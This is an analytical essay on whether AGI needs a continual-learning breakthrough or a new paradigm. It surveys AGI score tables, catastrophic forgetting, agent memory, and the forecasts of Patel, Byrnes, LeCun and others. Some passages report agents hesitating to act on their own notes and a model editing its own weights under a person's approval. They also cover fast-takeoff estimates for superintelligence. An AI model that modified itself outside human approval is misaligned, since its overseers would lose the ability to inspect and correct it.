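METR's time horizons compare agents with capable people who are new to a project. After a few months, those people would know the code, the customers and their own usual mistakes, and they would be much faster. Today's agents mostly don't improve this way, because their weights stay fixed while they work. Some forecasters think this is the last big gap. They expect ordinary engineering to supply the rest if someone finds a way to give models continual learning.

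### Ten abilities, one of them at zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the numbers behind this view. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it divides this into ten abilities worth ten points each. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to correlate. Many of the paper's tests resemble those psychologists give to people, such as putting nonsense words into alphabetical order or working out a hidden rule for sorting cards.

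Khoja and Hiscott then estimated how large an advance each gap requires. Khoja is also one of the authors of the definition.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Advance needed, according to Khoja and Hiscott |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | None |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Ordinary engineering |
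| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Standard breakthrough |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Ordinary engineering |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Ordinary engineering |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Several of the "ordinary engineering" grades are based on how fast scores were rising. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%. The human average is 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for spatial layouts, they scored 38.8% and 59.7%. Khoja and Hiscott also think models lose points on reasoning mostly because of weak visual perception, since top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they get the puzzles as text. GPT-5 hallucinated (stated false information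 with confidence) on more than 30% of the questions in one benchmark, but Anthropic's Claude models did so far less, so known methods can evidently reduce hallucination.

The grade for understanding how physical objects behave has the least support. On IntPhys 2, where a model judges whether the events in a video are physically plausible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott had no upward trend to cite and simply expected general progress to help. But a company that sells software could probably do without this ability.

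Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero. The tests include requests for things like the family's grocery list, the plot of a film from last weekend, or a balance sheet in a format the team agreed on earlier in the week. A model can compensate by keeping everything in a long context. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one ability hides a weakness in another. They think it fails once a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

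Khoja and Hiscott expected a standard breakthrough, not a paradigm shift, because the leading AI companies were putting a lot of effort into memory and had ideas close to existing methods. Amodei, for example, had suggested training models specifically to learn within their context, or updating their weights while they worked. This is thin evidence. Plausible ideas did precede the reasoning models, but researchers have known since the late 1980s that neural networks forget old skills when they learn new ones, and the plausible remedies proposed since then haven't solved the problem.

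### What the score would and wouldn't show

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on a repost of his article with Hiscott, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast, but he did not change the dates or percentages.

It is hard to tell how much models have improved since GPT-5. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used their original table. Without running the tests, Benjamin Todd guessed in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4 in an agent harness would do better, especially on memory, but he highly doubted that it would reach 100%.

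Todd's guess depends on letting the model use the harness, and the definition doesn't settle whether it may. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the definition for letting the grader choose the memory conditions, the weights and the way of combining scores. A model with no long-term memory can score at most 90, so one that reaches 95 must have earned at least five of the ten memory points. An agent with a good filing system could probably earn those five points by recalling a grocery list, an address and the plot of a film, without getting any better at its job.

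*Continual Learning*, an essay on the definition, distinguishes a system with a good memory, which stores and retrieves its experiences, from one that learns continually, which also changes how it handles the next case. The essay adds that a score stuck at zero gives forecasters no trend to extrapolate, and concludes that confident dates for AGI are an illusion. That conclusion goes a bit far, because systems can improve while still scoring zero on a test, but it's a fair warning about Khoja's percentages. They are one informed person's judgement, since the memory scores show no trend from which to derive them.

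A high total is also weak evidence that a model could run a company. Planning is worth one point out of 100, and GPT-5 earned it. The sample question for that point is to plan a 14-day trip to three cities that fits the available flights. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could score 90% and still be badly handicapped by amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. Even if Khoja is right about the date, the resulting system might match an educated adult on every listed ability and still be unable to run a business unsupervised for a year.

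### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, reached a similar view by trying to get LLMs to do his office work. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending over a hundred hours on tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips to post and help him write. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, which should have suited them perfectly because they were short and involved only text. It bothered him more that the models stayed at five. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked, without anyone designing a training exercise for each part of their work.

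Patel compares rewriting prompts for a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After a student's first mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong for the next student to read. No student learns to play from these instructions, however good they become. Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped in 2025, the models of the time would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment, even with more data on each job.

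Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He also gave even odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human. An AI video editor, for example, would understand his channel after six months as well as a person would. He expected a sudden jump in the value of AI after that, because copies of one model could work in thousands of jobs and pool what they learned.

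By December, Patel's estimate had hardly changed. In *What are we scaling?* (2025), he expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also pointed out that AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build environments that train models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this effort would be wasted if a model that learns like a person were close, since it could pick up Excel at work. The spending shows little more than that the companies weren't relying on such a model arriving soon. A model that can use Excel is worth money today, so a company might build one even if it expected to solve continual learning in two years.

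Researchers disagreed about how hard the problem was. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel. Amodei thought there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The experiments published by November of that year fell far short of one.

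Two replies to Patel's June essay address the central disagreement. In one, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, gave a 50% chance that continual learning would arrive by the end of 2028. He expected AI to automate programming around then and speed up the search for better methods. He also pictured a clumsy first version, in which a company trains its model a little more every week, and later every day, on data from its work.

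In the other reply, Ryan Greenblatt thought people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting after very few examples, which is roughly what RL does. Models do this worse because they judge their own results less reliably and need many more examples. He saw both as differences of degree, and both were shrinking. If he's right, continual learning may arrive gradually through ordinary engineering, and no single breakthrough is missing. He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most useful work. In mid-2025, agents were failing at programming tasks that take a person three hours, which is too short for learning on the job to matter much.

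### Why new training damages old skills

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it works, but training on something new can damage what it already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Let θ stand for all the model's weights. Let L_A(θ) be its loss (a measure of error) on an old skill A, and L_B(θ) its loss on a new skill B. The gradient ∇L_B(θ) is the direction in which the error on B rises fastest, so training on B moves the weights a small distance η the opposite way:

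θ′ = θ − η ∇L_B(θ)

The effect on the old skill is approximately

L_A(θ′) ≈ L_A(θ) − η ∇L_A(θ) · ∇L_B(θ)

If the dot product at the end is positive, the change of weights that reduces the error on B also reduces the error on A. If it is negative, the error on A goes up. If the model has already learned A as well as it can, ∇L_A(θ) is zero and the effect depends on a smaller term that the approximation leaves out. That term can't be negative at a minimum of L_A, so a small enough step leaves performance on A about the same at best.

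A model with a single weight w illustrates the damage. Suppose L_A = (w − 1)² and L_B = (w + 1)², and training on A has left w at 1, where the error on A is zero and the error on B is 4. One step on B with η = 0.1 moves w to 0.6. The error on B falls to 2.56, and the error on A rises to 0.16. More steps on B would move w toward −1, where the error on A is 4.

Real models have billions of weights, and some setting of them usually works for both skills. But the training data for B contains no information about A, so training on B alone does nothing to keep the weights near such a setting. Developers can prevent most of the damage by mixing old data with the new. That works for an occasional new version of a model, but it would be expensive to repeat every night for every customer.

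Narrower models already cope with this fairly well. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning methods on maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, which had put 25 product configurations into production over five years. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the older ones, and the factory produced too much sensor data to store it all and retrain on it. Continual learning reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to a wide range of alternatives, including ordinary fine-tuning. But those models had one job with a clear measure of success. An agent that runs a company has hundreds of jobs, and training it on last month's invoices might make it worse at negotiating.

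A model learning on the job would also have very little to train on. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on how agents might manage without continual learning, notes that attempts to update a model's weights on the job usually lead to forgetting or tiny changes, because a day's work yields so little useful data. A company might launch four products in a year, and at present a model can't learn much from four training examples, though a person can learn a lot from four launches.

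### Keeping everything in view

There are three main ways around this problem. The simplest is to leave the weights unchanged and put more into the context, so the model can reread its past mistakes and the corrections on every turn.

This does produce learning for as long as the record lasts. When Patel wrote an essay with an LLM, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but after he replaced them with his own versions, it began to make good ones. More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that test how efficiently a player learns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally needs about as many actions as people do, although Astra's score depended heavily on how the harness managed its context.

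Context length limits how much a model can learn this way, and Todd puts the limit at about a week of experience. An agent that read and wrote 32 tokens a second around the clock would get through about 1 billion tokens in a year. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the length. Going from 2 million tokens to 1 billion, a 500-fold increase, therefore requires 250,000 times as many comparisons. Patel considered that increase implausible without a new architecture, according to TBPN Digest's *why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025). Some forms of attention skip many of the comparisons, so length is more a problem of computation than a fixed limit, but a model also has to find the one relevant remark in all that text.

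### Notes the agent writes for itself

The second approach stores the experience outside the model. The agent writes down what it thinks it will need, and the harness saves the notes in files or a database. On a later task, the agent or the harness searches the notes and copies the relevant ones into the context. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns against confusing this kind of memory with a long context. A system can have an enormous context and remember nothing once the session ends, or it can get through a very long task with a short context by summarising aggressively.

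Notes are indispensable for some work. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents on tasks spread over several sessions, in which a user might, for example, renegotiate an amount agreed earlier. The researchers checked that the necessary facts didn't leak into the later sessions. Without memory, the agents never succeeded, and neither did Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5 in a smaller check of 50 episodes in one domain. A more intelligent model still can't guess a figure it has never seen. Such tasks therefore require memory of some kind, but the result doesn't show whether an agent with notes becomes more skilled.

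The same check also suggested that models trained to be safe may hesitate to act on a note if they can't tell where it came from, since an amount that changes between sessions looks a lot like a fraudster's gradual manipulation. The researchers saw this in one small test and didn't claim it was general. If it is, an agent running a company would have to decide which of its own records to trust without being able to ask anyone.

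The other weakness of notes is that they leave things out. When Patel used Claude Code, it condensed a long session into a summary about every half hour. He found that it would then often undo an improvement they had worked hard to find, because the summary didn't include the reason for it. He expected this to be worse outside programming, where less of what people know is already written down.

### Changing the weights after deployment

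The third approach is the one that most people have in mind when they talk about a breakthrough. A basic version works like this:

1. The harness saves the agent's attempts together with evidence of how they turned out, such as a customer's correction.
2. A person or another model turns this material into training examples or rewards.
3. A training program updates the weights. It can change the model itself or only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen ones, which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest as a possible form of long-term memory.
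4. Tests on old tasks show whether the update has damaged anything, and the developer discards it if so.
5. The updated model goes back to work, and the cycle starts again.

Companies already sell parts of this ability. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. Its customers connect an open model to their work applications and collect feedback on the model's performance, and the platform retrains the model automatically. The legal AI company Harvey and the finance company Rogo use the platform to teach models the details of contracts and business valuation. These are the start-up's own claims, and a list of customers doesn't show how much the models improved.

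In a preprint of 16 November 2026, researchers went further and let a model rewrite its own weights. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave an open model access to its 27 billion weights, a set of graded answers to practice math problems, and a programming workspace with the usual training tools switched off, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The model could test an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In the main set of eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised it by 4 points, and the third by half a point, which could have been luck.

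The gains didn't accumulate, which is the most important limitation for learning on the job. Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second edit would build on the first or undo it. The problems also had known answers, unlike a company's decisions. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. This is early work on one family of models, and nobody appears to have replicated it.

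Two weeks earlier, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported a larger gain in a blog post. They had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But Astra was repairing a known bug in that model, and Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* points out that the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who wasn't involved, thought Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people. The work shows that a strong model can make deliberate changes to a weak one, but not that a model can learn a trade.

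Weight updates also make an agent harder to leave alone. Its owner can read and delete a note, but nobody can read a changed weight in the same way. Fan, Liu and their colleagues want a person to approve every model that has modified itself, and Trajectory insists on keeping humans in control of training. An agent that needs approval every time it updates its weights is still supervised, even if it learns well.

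### Whether good notes would be enough

Some people expect the breakthrough to be unnecessary. *When Memories Get Good* assumes that nobody works out how to update a model's weights while it works, and argues that long contexts, high-quality summaries and detailed documentation could still produce something that functions like learning on the job. All of these are already improving through ordinary engineering. Companies give the idea some support, since they survive the departure of nearly everyone who works for them, partly because staff write things down. A model can also read a thousand pages of documentation before each task, which no employee would do.

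Patel answers that notes don't build skill, and uses learning the saxophone as his example. The example favours his side because hardly anyone can learn a physical skill like playing an instrument from text. Much of what an agent would learn at a company is easier to write down, such as that a supplier ships late, or that a customer who says "soon" means this week. It is harder to write down how to tell which complaints point to a real problem with the product, and an experienced manager may not be able to explain how she does it.

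Patel's experience with the essay suggests a middle position. The model picked up his style from passages he had rewritten, not from a description of it. An agent could save such examples and retrieve the most similar ones when it needs them, which would preserve more of the skill than a summary does. This works if each decision needs only a handful of examples. If good judgement depends on thousands of small lessons at once, they won't fit in the context and have to be compressed into the weights.

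So the disagreement is about how much of a job consists of facts and examples an agent can look up. In customer service, that may be nearly the whole job. Setting prices or choosing products probably depends more on knowledge that nobody has written down, but no experiment has measured how much.

### A month of work without an upgrade

A fairly simple experiment would help settle whether an agent can learn on the job. Researchers would give it a month of real work, without upgrading the underlying model, and check whether it fails less often on new tasks at the end than at the start. The tasks have to be new because an agent that repeats a task it has already solved may only be looking up the answer.

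The comparison also needs a control, because any agent will appear to improve if the work gets easier during the month. The experimenter should also give the final tasks to a fresh copy of the agent, with the same model and harness but no experience of the job. To test whether notes are enough, one experienced agent should have only its notes while another also receives weight updates. Repeating some of the first week's tasks with the details changed would show whether either has forgotten anything.

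Comparing the two takes a manageable number of tasks unless the agent is already very good. If the fresh copy fails on 20% of tasks and the experienced agent on 10%, testing each on about 200 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the failure rates are 2% and 1%, each needs about 2,300 tasks.

*AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the annual State of AI Report, forecasts that after working for customers for a month, an agent will fail half as often on new tasks, even though its model stays the same. That would be a large effect. On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1, the odds of failure are proportional to the length of the task divided by the horizon, so halving a low failure rate is about the same as doubling the horizon for that kind of work. With new models, the horizon has recently doubled about every four months.

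The prediction will be graded in the 2027 report. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, so the report's record is no reason to think this one is likely. The prediction also doesn't specify how the agent must improve. An agent that halved its failures using notes alone would be good evidence that ordinary engineering can supply learning on the job, at least for that kind of work. Khoja, Hiscott and Patel would have much better evidence that a breakthrough is needed if agents with notes soon stopped improving while those with updated weights kept improving.

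## One new learning method in place of the present one

Khoja, Hiscott and Patel want to add an ability to the LLM, but others think the LLM is the wrong thing to build on. A good manager uses one brain to learn the business, plan ahead and notice when a plan is failing. On this view, these abilities come together because they arise from one way of learning, which LLMs lack and which would take a paradigm shift to develop.

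Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and the brain's algorithms, expects someone to work out how the brain learns. Yann LeCun has instead outlined a machine that plans by predicting the effects of its actions.

### The argument from the brain

The billion-dollar company is Byrnes's own example, from *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). If people were like current AI, he writes, they could do narrow bits of founding a company, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together. People manage without angels, and he builds his argument on that:

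1. All humans share roughly one brain design. A small genome specifies it, and it has learned to farm, do science and run companies.
2. So a fairly simple general learning algorithm exists, and AI researchers haven't found it yet.
3. LLMs draw their power mainly from imitating human text, and they don't have this algorithm.
4. Once a system built on it does anything impressive, perhaps 0–30 person-years of work will take it to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

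The brain is almost certainly a general learner. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to specify individually, so most of them must come from growth and learning. Evolution also had little time to redesign the brain after humans and chimpanzees split, and it couldn't have selected directly for skills early humans never needed, such as building rockets.

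Byrnes thinks the essential part is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. He points out that a correct and complete theory would let someone write a simulation that could see, talk and found companies, whereas the existing simulations are toys.

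If he's right, nobody would have to prepare an AI for a particular job. He expects that developers who want an LLM to run a restaurant will have to collect e-mails and files from successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for RL. Human owners learn the job without either. Ryan Greenblatt replied that the need for preparation hardly matters if AI can do it quickly and cheaply. But much of the data an AI would need to run a new company doesn't exist until that company has made mistakes.

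### Whether the missing part is one simple thing

Several readers of *Foom & Doom 1* accepted that the brain is a general learner but doubted that its learning method is both simple and missing from AI.

One reader thought transformers might already do what the cortex does. He quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's claim that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". He also pointed out that several quite different network designs now roughly match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Another reader answered that the approach these designs share could equally be what limits them. That seems right, because similar performance on text among networks trained on text is little evidence of whether a different kind of training would produce a better manager.

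A reader who had modelled the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions, thought instead that LLMs lacked any equivalent of the areas beneath the cortex. The cortex and the transformer both seemed to him to build a giant predictive model of the world, so he expected AGI to be an LLM with some extra parts added. The company would then need one or more additions to an LLM rather than a replacement for it, which would change the number of breakthroughs a good deal. Byrnes answered a similar suggestion by saying that the brain's other components are either irrelevant to LLMs or, like learning from errors in predicted reward, already familiar to the people who build them.

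The brain's intelligence might also depend on many details. Evolution works in small steps, each of which normally has to be useful by itself. Another reader therefore imagined 20 separate innovations that each make a brain somewhat smarter, which researchers would have to find one by one. The genome certainly has room for 20. Byrnes replies that much of the brain's complexity is irrelevant, since an AI doesn't need to know which muscles to contract to vomit. Someone else compared the brain to a steam engine, which engineers improved through a long line of cruder engines that all worked. But anyone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in.

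The size of the genome puts an upper limit on how complicated the design can be, but that limit is too high to settle the question, because 750 megabytes is an enormous program by the standards of machine learning. Greenblatt doubted that even a simple core would be found quickly. He thought a 30-page guide could convey much of how modern LLMs work, yet the field took many years to develop them.

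Byrnes can more easily explain how the algorithm could be simple and still undiscovered, since simple things can be hard to find. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them an elegant framework, and travellers carried suitcases for a long time before anyone put wheels on them. He concedes that such delays are rare for technologies with this much money at stake.

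### How much of an LLM is imitation

Pretraining makes a model more likely to produce a phrase in the contexts where it appeared in the training data. Byrnes contrasts this with a person who hears something she doesn't follow and answers "huh?" instead of repeating it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. Byrnes argues that an LLM trained without any grammatical text would not invent a grammatical language.

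According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI got from GPT-1 to GPT-4 largely by increasing pretraining a millionfold. Since 2024, developers have relied much more on RL, which rewards a model for results and so doesn't require it to copy anyone. If LLMs now learn mostly from their own successes, Byrnes's third step is out of date.

He answered this in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). Pretraining corrects the model at every token, but RL may deliver a single "right" or "wrong" after thousands of them. Even if RL took half of all training compute, he estimates, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He also measures each contribution by how far it raises the chance of success on a task from p₁ to p₂:

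bits = log₂(p₂ / p₁)

Suppose a random network has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of completing some task. Imitation raises that to one in 1,000, a gain of 322 bits, and RL then raises it to 90%, a gain of about 10 bits. These numbers are invented, but a 2025 experiment gives some support to the idea that imitation contributes far more than RL. When a model trained with RL could solve a problem, the same model without the RL could generally solve it too, given up to a thousand or so tries. Byrnes warns that this experiment used older, open models.

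Researchers at Nvidia reported in 2025 that their RL-trained models succeeded on some tasks where the original models failed no matter how many times they tried. Byrnes doubts that this shows new abilities. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises that 10% to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time without having learned any new kind of step.

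This is a fair account of the arithmetic, but it also supports the optimists about present methods. An agent that goes from never finishing to finishing a third of the time has gained what they say it needs. People have written a great deal about running companies, so reliably following steps already written down might be enough to run an ordinary one. Byrnes's point is stronger when a business needs ideas that nobody has had.

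Bits are also a poor measure of importance. One reader pointed out that a few hundred lines of code can specify an entire RL algorithm, while a model also uses bits to store trivia, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. If RL mainly shapes how a model reasons and what goals it pursues, the small share of information it contributes could matter more than the rest. Byrnes mostly agreed, but added that pretraining shapes goals too.

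The evidence that imitation supplies most of what LLMs know is fairly good, but it doesn't show that LLMs can't reach the company. In 2025 Byrnes stated that LLMs would never scale to superintelligence, and said he would not argue for the claim in that piece. A reader of his later post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* complained that he still hadn't explained why imitation couldn't lead to distant discoveries.

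### Thirty person-years

Byrnes's thirty person-years is equivalent to ten people working for three years. *AI 2027* puts the same stretch at millions of person-years of research. But Byrnes starts counting only when the new system does something visibly impressive that LLMs can't, so his figure leaves out all the work needed to get that far. He guesses that superintelligence is 5 to 25 years away, and that at most two of those years will come after the first impressive results.

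Byrnes's reason is that imitation gives LLMs a head start that a brain-like system wouldn't have. He compares the new system to AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Such a program has to learn from scratch, and whatever gets it to a skilled human's level will take it past that level with little extra effort. If the developers got stuck, they could look for the remaining tricks in about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. LLMs have needed a long series of improvements, but Byrnes argued in a July 2026 addition to the post that these improvements came from LLMs' dependence on data and compute, which brain-like AI wouldn't share.

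He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations. At Greenblatt's 2025 prices, that would cost roughly $13,000. Tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system, and one of these systems might found its first company before most people had heard of the method.

Greenblatt disputed nearly all of this. Go programs took years to pass through the human range, and some did quite well by imitating human play. He estimated that going from a skilled player to far beyond the best one took 30 to 300 times as much compute. He expected the first version of any new method to be inefficient, run on a huge cluster, and borrow whatever it could from LLMs, all of which would make the change more gradual. Byrnes thinks borrowing from LLMs would be counterproductive, since a reflex that made Alice repeat Bob's words would make it harder for her to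 understand them. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from one another's behaviour, and that an AI with far more examples could do more of it.

He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips would take an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent within two weeks. That is a more extreme event than Byrnes's central forecast, so the two disagree less than it sounds. He also gave a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there will be a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress.

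Greenblatt has the stronger argument, because new technology usually works badly before it works well. Byrnes can reply that brain-like AI is working badly now, in toy models that nobody notices. But he offers his figure of 0–30 person-years with an "I dunno", and it assumes there is a simple core, which the brain argument didn't establish. If there are 20 innovations still to find, the last ten might take much longer than 30 person-years.

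### LeCun's world model

LeCun's case starts from what the machine predicts. A world model is an internal model that predicts what will happen, including what an action will cause. An LLM can give every possible next token a probability because the tokens come from a fixed list. Video has no such list. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* explains that the number of possible next frames is enormous and that a single pixel means nothing by itself. Someone watching a car approach a red light can predict that it will stop, but not how every leaf by the road will move.

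LeCun wants the machine to ignore the leaves. It has an encoder, E, which turns a scene into a list of numbers describing what matters in it, and a predictor, P, which works only on those descriptions. Given a scene x, an action a and the scene y that follows, training reduces the error

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The machine never has to generate y. But the encoder can then get a perfect score by giving every scene the same description, so training needs an extra constraint that keeps the descriptions informative.

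Planning with such a model goes like this:

1. The encoder describes the present situation.
2. The machine proposes a series of actions, and the predictor works out the situation after each one.
3. A cost function scores how bad the predicted situations are.
4. The machine adjusts the actions until the total cost is as low as it can get, carries out the first one, looks at the result and plans again.

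An agent setting prices could compare the likely results of three prices before showing any of them to customers. For longer plans, LeCun proposes stacking these models, with the upper levels predicting further ahead in less detail. "Open a second shop" would be one action at the top level and thousands at the bottom level.

LLM agents can already do a version of this by writing out what each option might lead to. LeCun objects that text captures little of how the world behaves and that producing one token after another is a poor way to search for a plan. The first claim led him to a wrong prediction about the pushed table, a problem that later language models handled easily.

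LeCun accepts prediction as a way of learning, but he objects to what LLMs predict and how they use those predictions. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake in which predictive learning is the bulk, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and RL is the cherry. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* observes that LLM training now matches this picture, although RL may now use a lot of compute when training agents.

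### One design with several unsolved parts

His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a machine with six modules:

- **Perception** estimates the present state of the world.
- **The world model** predicts future states and fills in what perception missed.
- **The cost module** combines built-in drives with a trainable critic, which estimates costs that will arrive later.
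- **The actor** proposes actions and searches for the series with the lowest cost.
- **Short-term memory** keeps past, present and predicted states along with their costs.
- **The configurator** sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

The strongest result so far concerns the first two and a simple form of planning. In June 2025 LeCun and his colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data and moved unfamiliar objects to match a picture of the goal. For longer jobs, such as picking something up and putting it in the right place, people gave the robot a series of pictures to match in turn.

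Those pictures were sub-goals, which the owner of the company doesn't want to supply. In LeCun's design the configurator sets them, but his paper left open how it would learn to break a complex task into parts. The critic's task is also hard at a company, because a young firm has little revenue to judge by. Video doesn't show why customers leave, so a model of customers would have to learn from sales records, conversations and text, where LLMs have their biggest advantage.

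LeCun therefore offers one paradigm, but it probably requires more than one advance. His design shows how the parts fit together, which is valuable, and progress on the world model could make the other parts easier, but researchers still have to make each one work. If we count an advance wherever developers must wait for a new combination to succeed, learning to predict in abstract descriptions looks like one that has partly arrived, and learning to choose sub-goals looks like another that hasn't. Byrnes's hypothesis is closer to a single advance, because he expects one algorithm to learn most of what LeCun assigns to separate parts.

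Byrnes sees only an "off-chance" that LeCun's programme will lead to AGI. If it did produce a system that used language and solved problems LLMs can't, he would again expect superintelligence within two years.

### What LLM progress in 2026 changed

LeCun and Byrnes both think the present learning method has to be replaced. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. Byrnes wrote in 2026 that people can do a certain kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that LLMs can't do and never will.

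Comments on Byrnes's 2026 post raised the year's mathematical results, which looked like counterexamples. He compared two kinds of learning. A teenager who starts number theory may need years before she can read the notes she will later write as a professional. A mathematician who studies an LLM's proof can generally understand it with concepts she already has or can get from a textbook. AlphaZero, by contrast, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go and chess in training runs of 72 hours, and Byrnes sees nothing comparable in LLMs so far. The distinction is reasonable, but it sets a very demanding standard, since most mathematicians never start a new field and most people who start companies don't need to.

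LLMs do best where they have both human examples to imitate and a way to check answers automatically, as in debugging software. He regards it as an open question whether automatic checks alone can take an LLM arbitrarily far from anything people have thought of, and he knows of nobody who has shown that they can. If an LLM mastered a field that far from existing ideas, and human experts then needed years to learn its concepts, that would seriously undermine his claim about imitation. An LLM that ran the company unaided would refute him more directly, because he named that task himself. He admits that he finds it tricky to turn his proposed limit into predictions about anything less dramatic.

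If an agent with fixed weights kept getting better at an unfamiliar business for months, that would be evidence against Byrnes's view that a model can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. It would also be evidence against LeCun's view if the agent chose its own sub-goals and foresaw the results of its decisions without a separate world model.

The absence of the new methods so far is much weaker evidence. LeCun's programme should show steady gains on longer and less closely directed tasks, so several years without them would count against it. But Byrnes expects the algorithm he has in mind to look like an obscure research topic until shortly before it overtakes everything, so an uneventful 2027 would not surprise him. He notes that someone may have started on it ten years ago. Greenblatt thinks the AI spending boom favours the gradual view by about two to one, because that view predicted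 huge investment before superintelligence and the sudden view predicted nothing in particular.

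## The view that several separate advances are needed

Byrnes expects one algorithm to supply nearly everything that LLM agents lack, but Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil think agents lack several separate abilities, which may arrive years apart. Both worked on forecasting AI progress at the research institute Epoch AI before they co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In a 2025 interview they told Patel that AI had gained about one major ability every three years and still lacked several. Erdil expected AI to be able to do every remote job by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it by around 2040.

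### One ability every three years

Their argument goes like this:

1. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Between then and 2025, the compute in the largest training runs grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
2. AI gained three big abilities in roughly that time: complex games such as Go and Dota, then language, then abstract reasoning and coding. That is one for every three years or so, or one for every three orders of magnitude.
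3. To match people at remote work, AI might need three more: coherence over very long tasks, agency and autonomy, and full multimodal understanding, which means taking in images, sound and video as a person does.
4. Only three or four orders of magnitude of scaling were left before data centres, chip factories and power plants would take up a sizeable share of world output.

At the old rate, the remaining scaling pays for one more ability and perhaps part of a second.

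Three abilities are a small sample, and the list could easily be longer. AlexNet was itself a breakthrough in image recognition, and counting it gives four abilities, or one for every two and a half orders of magnitude at most.

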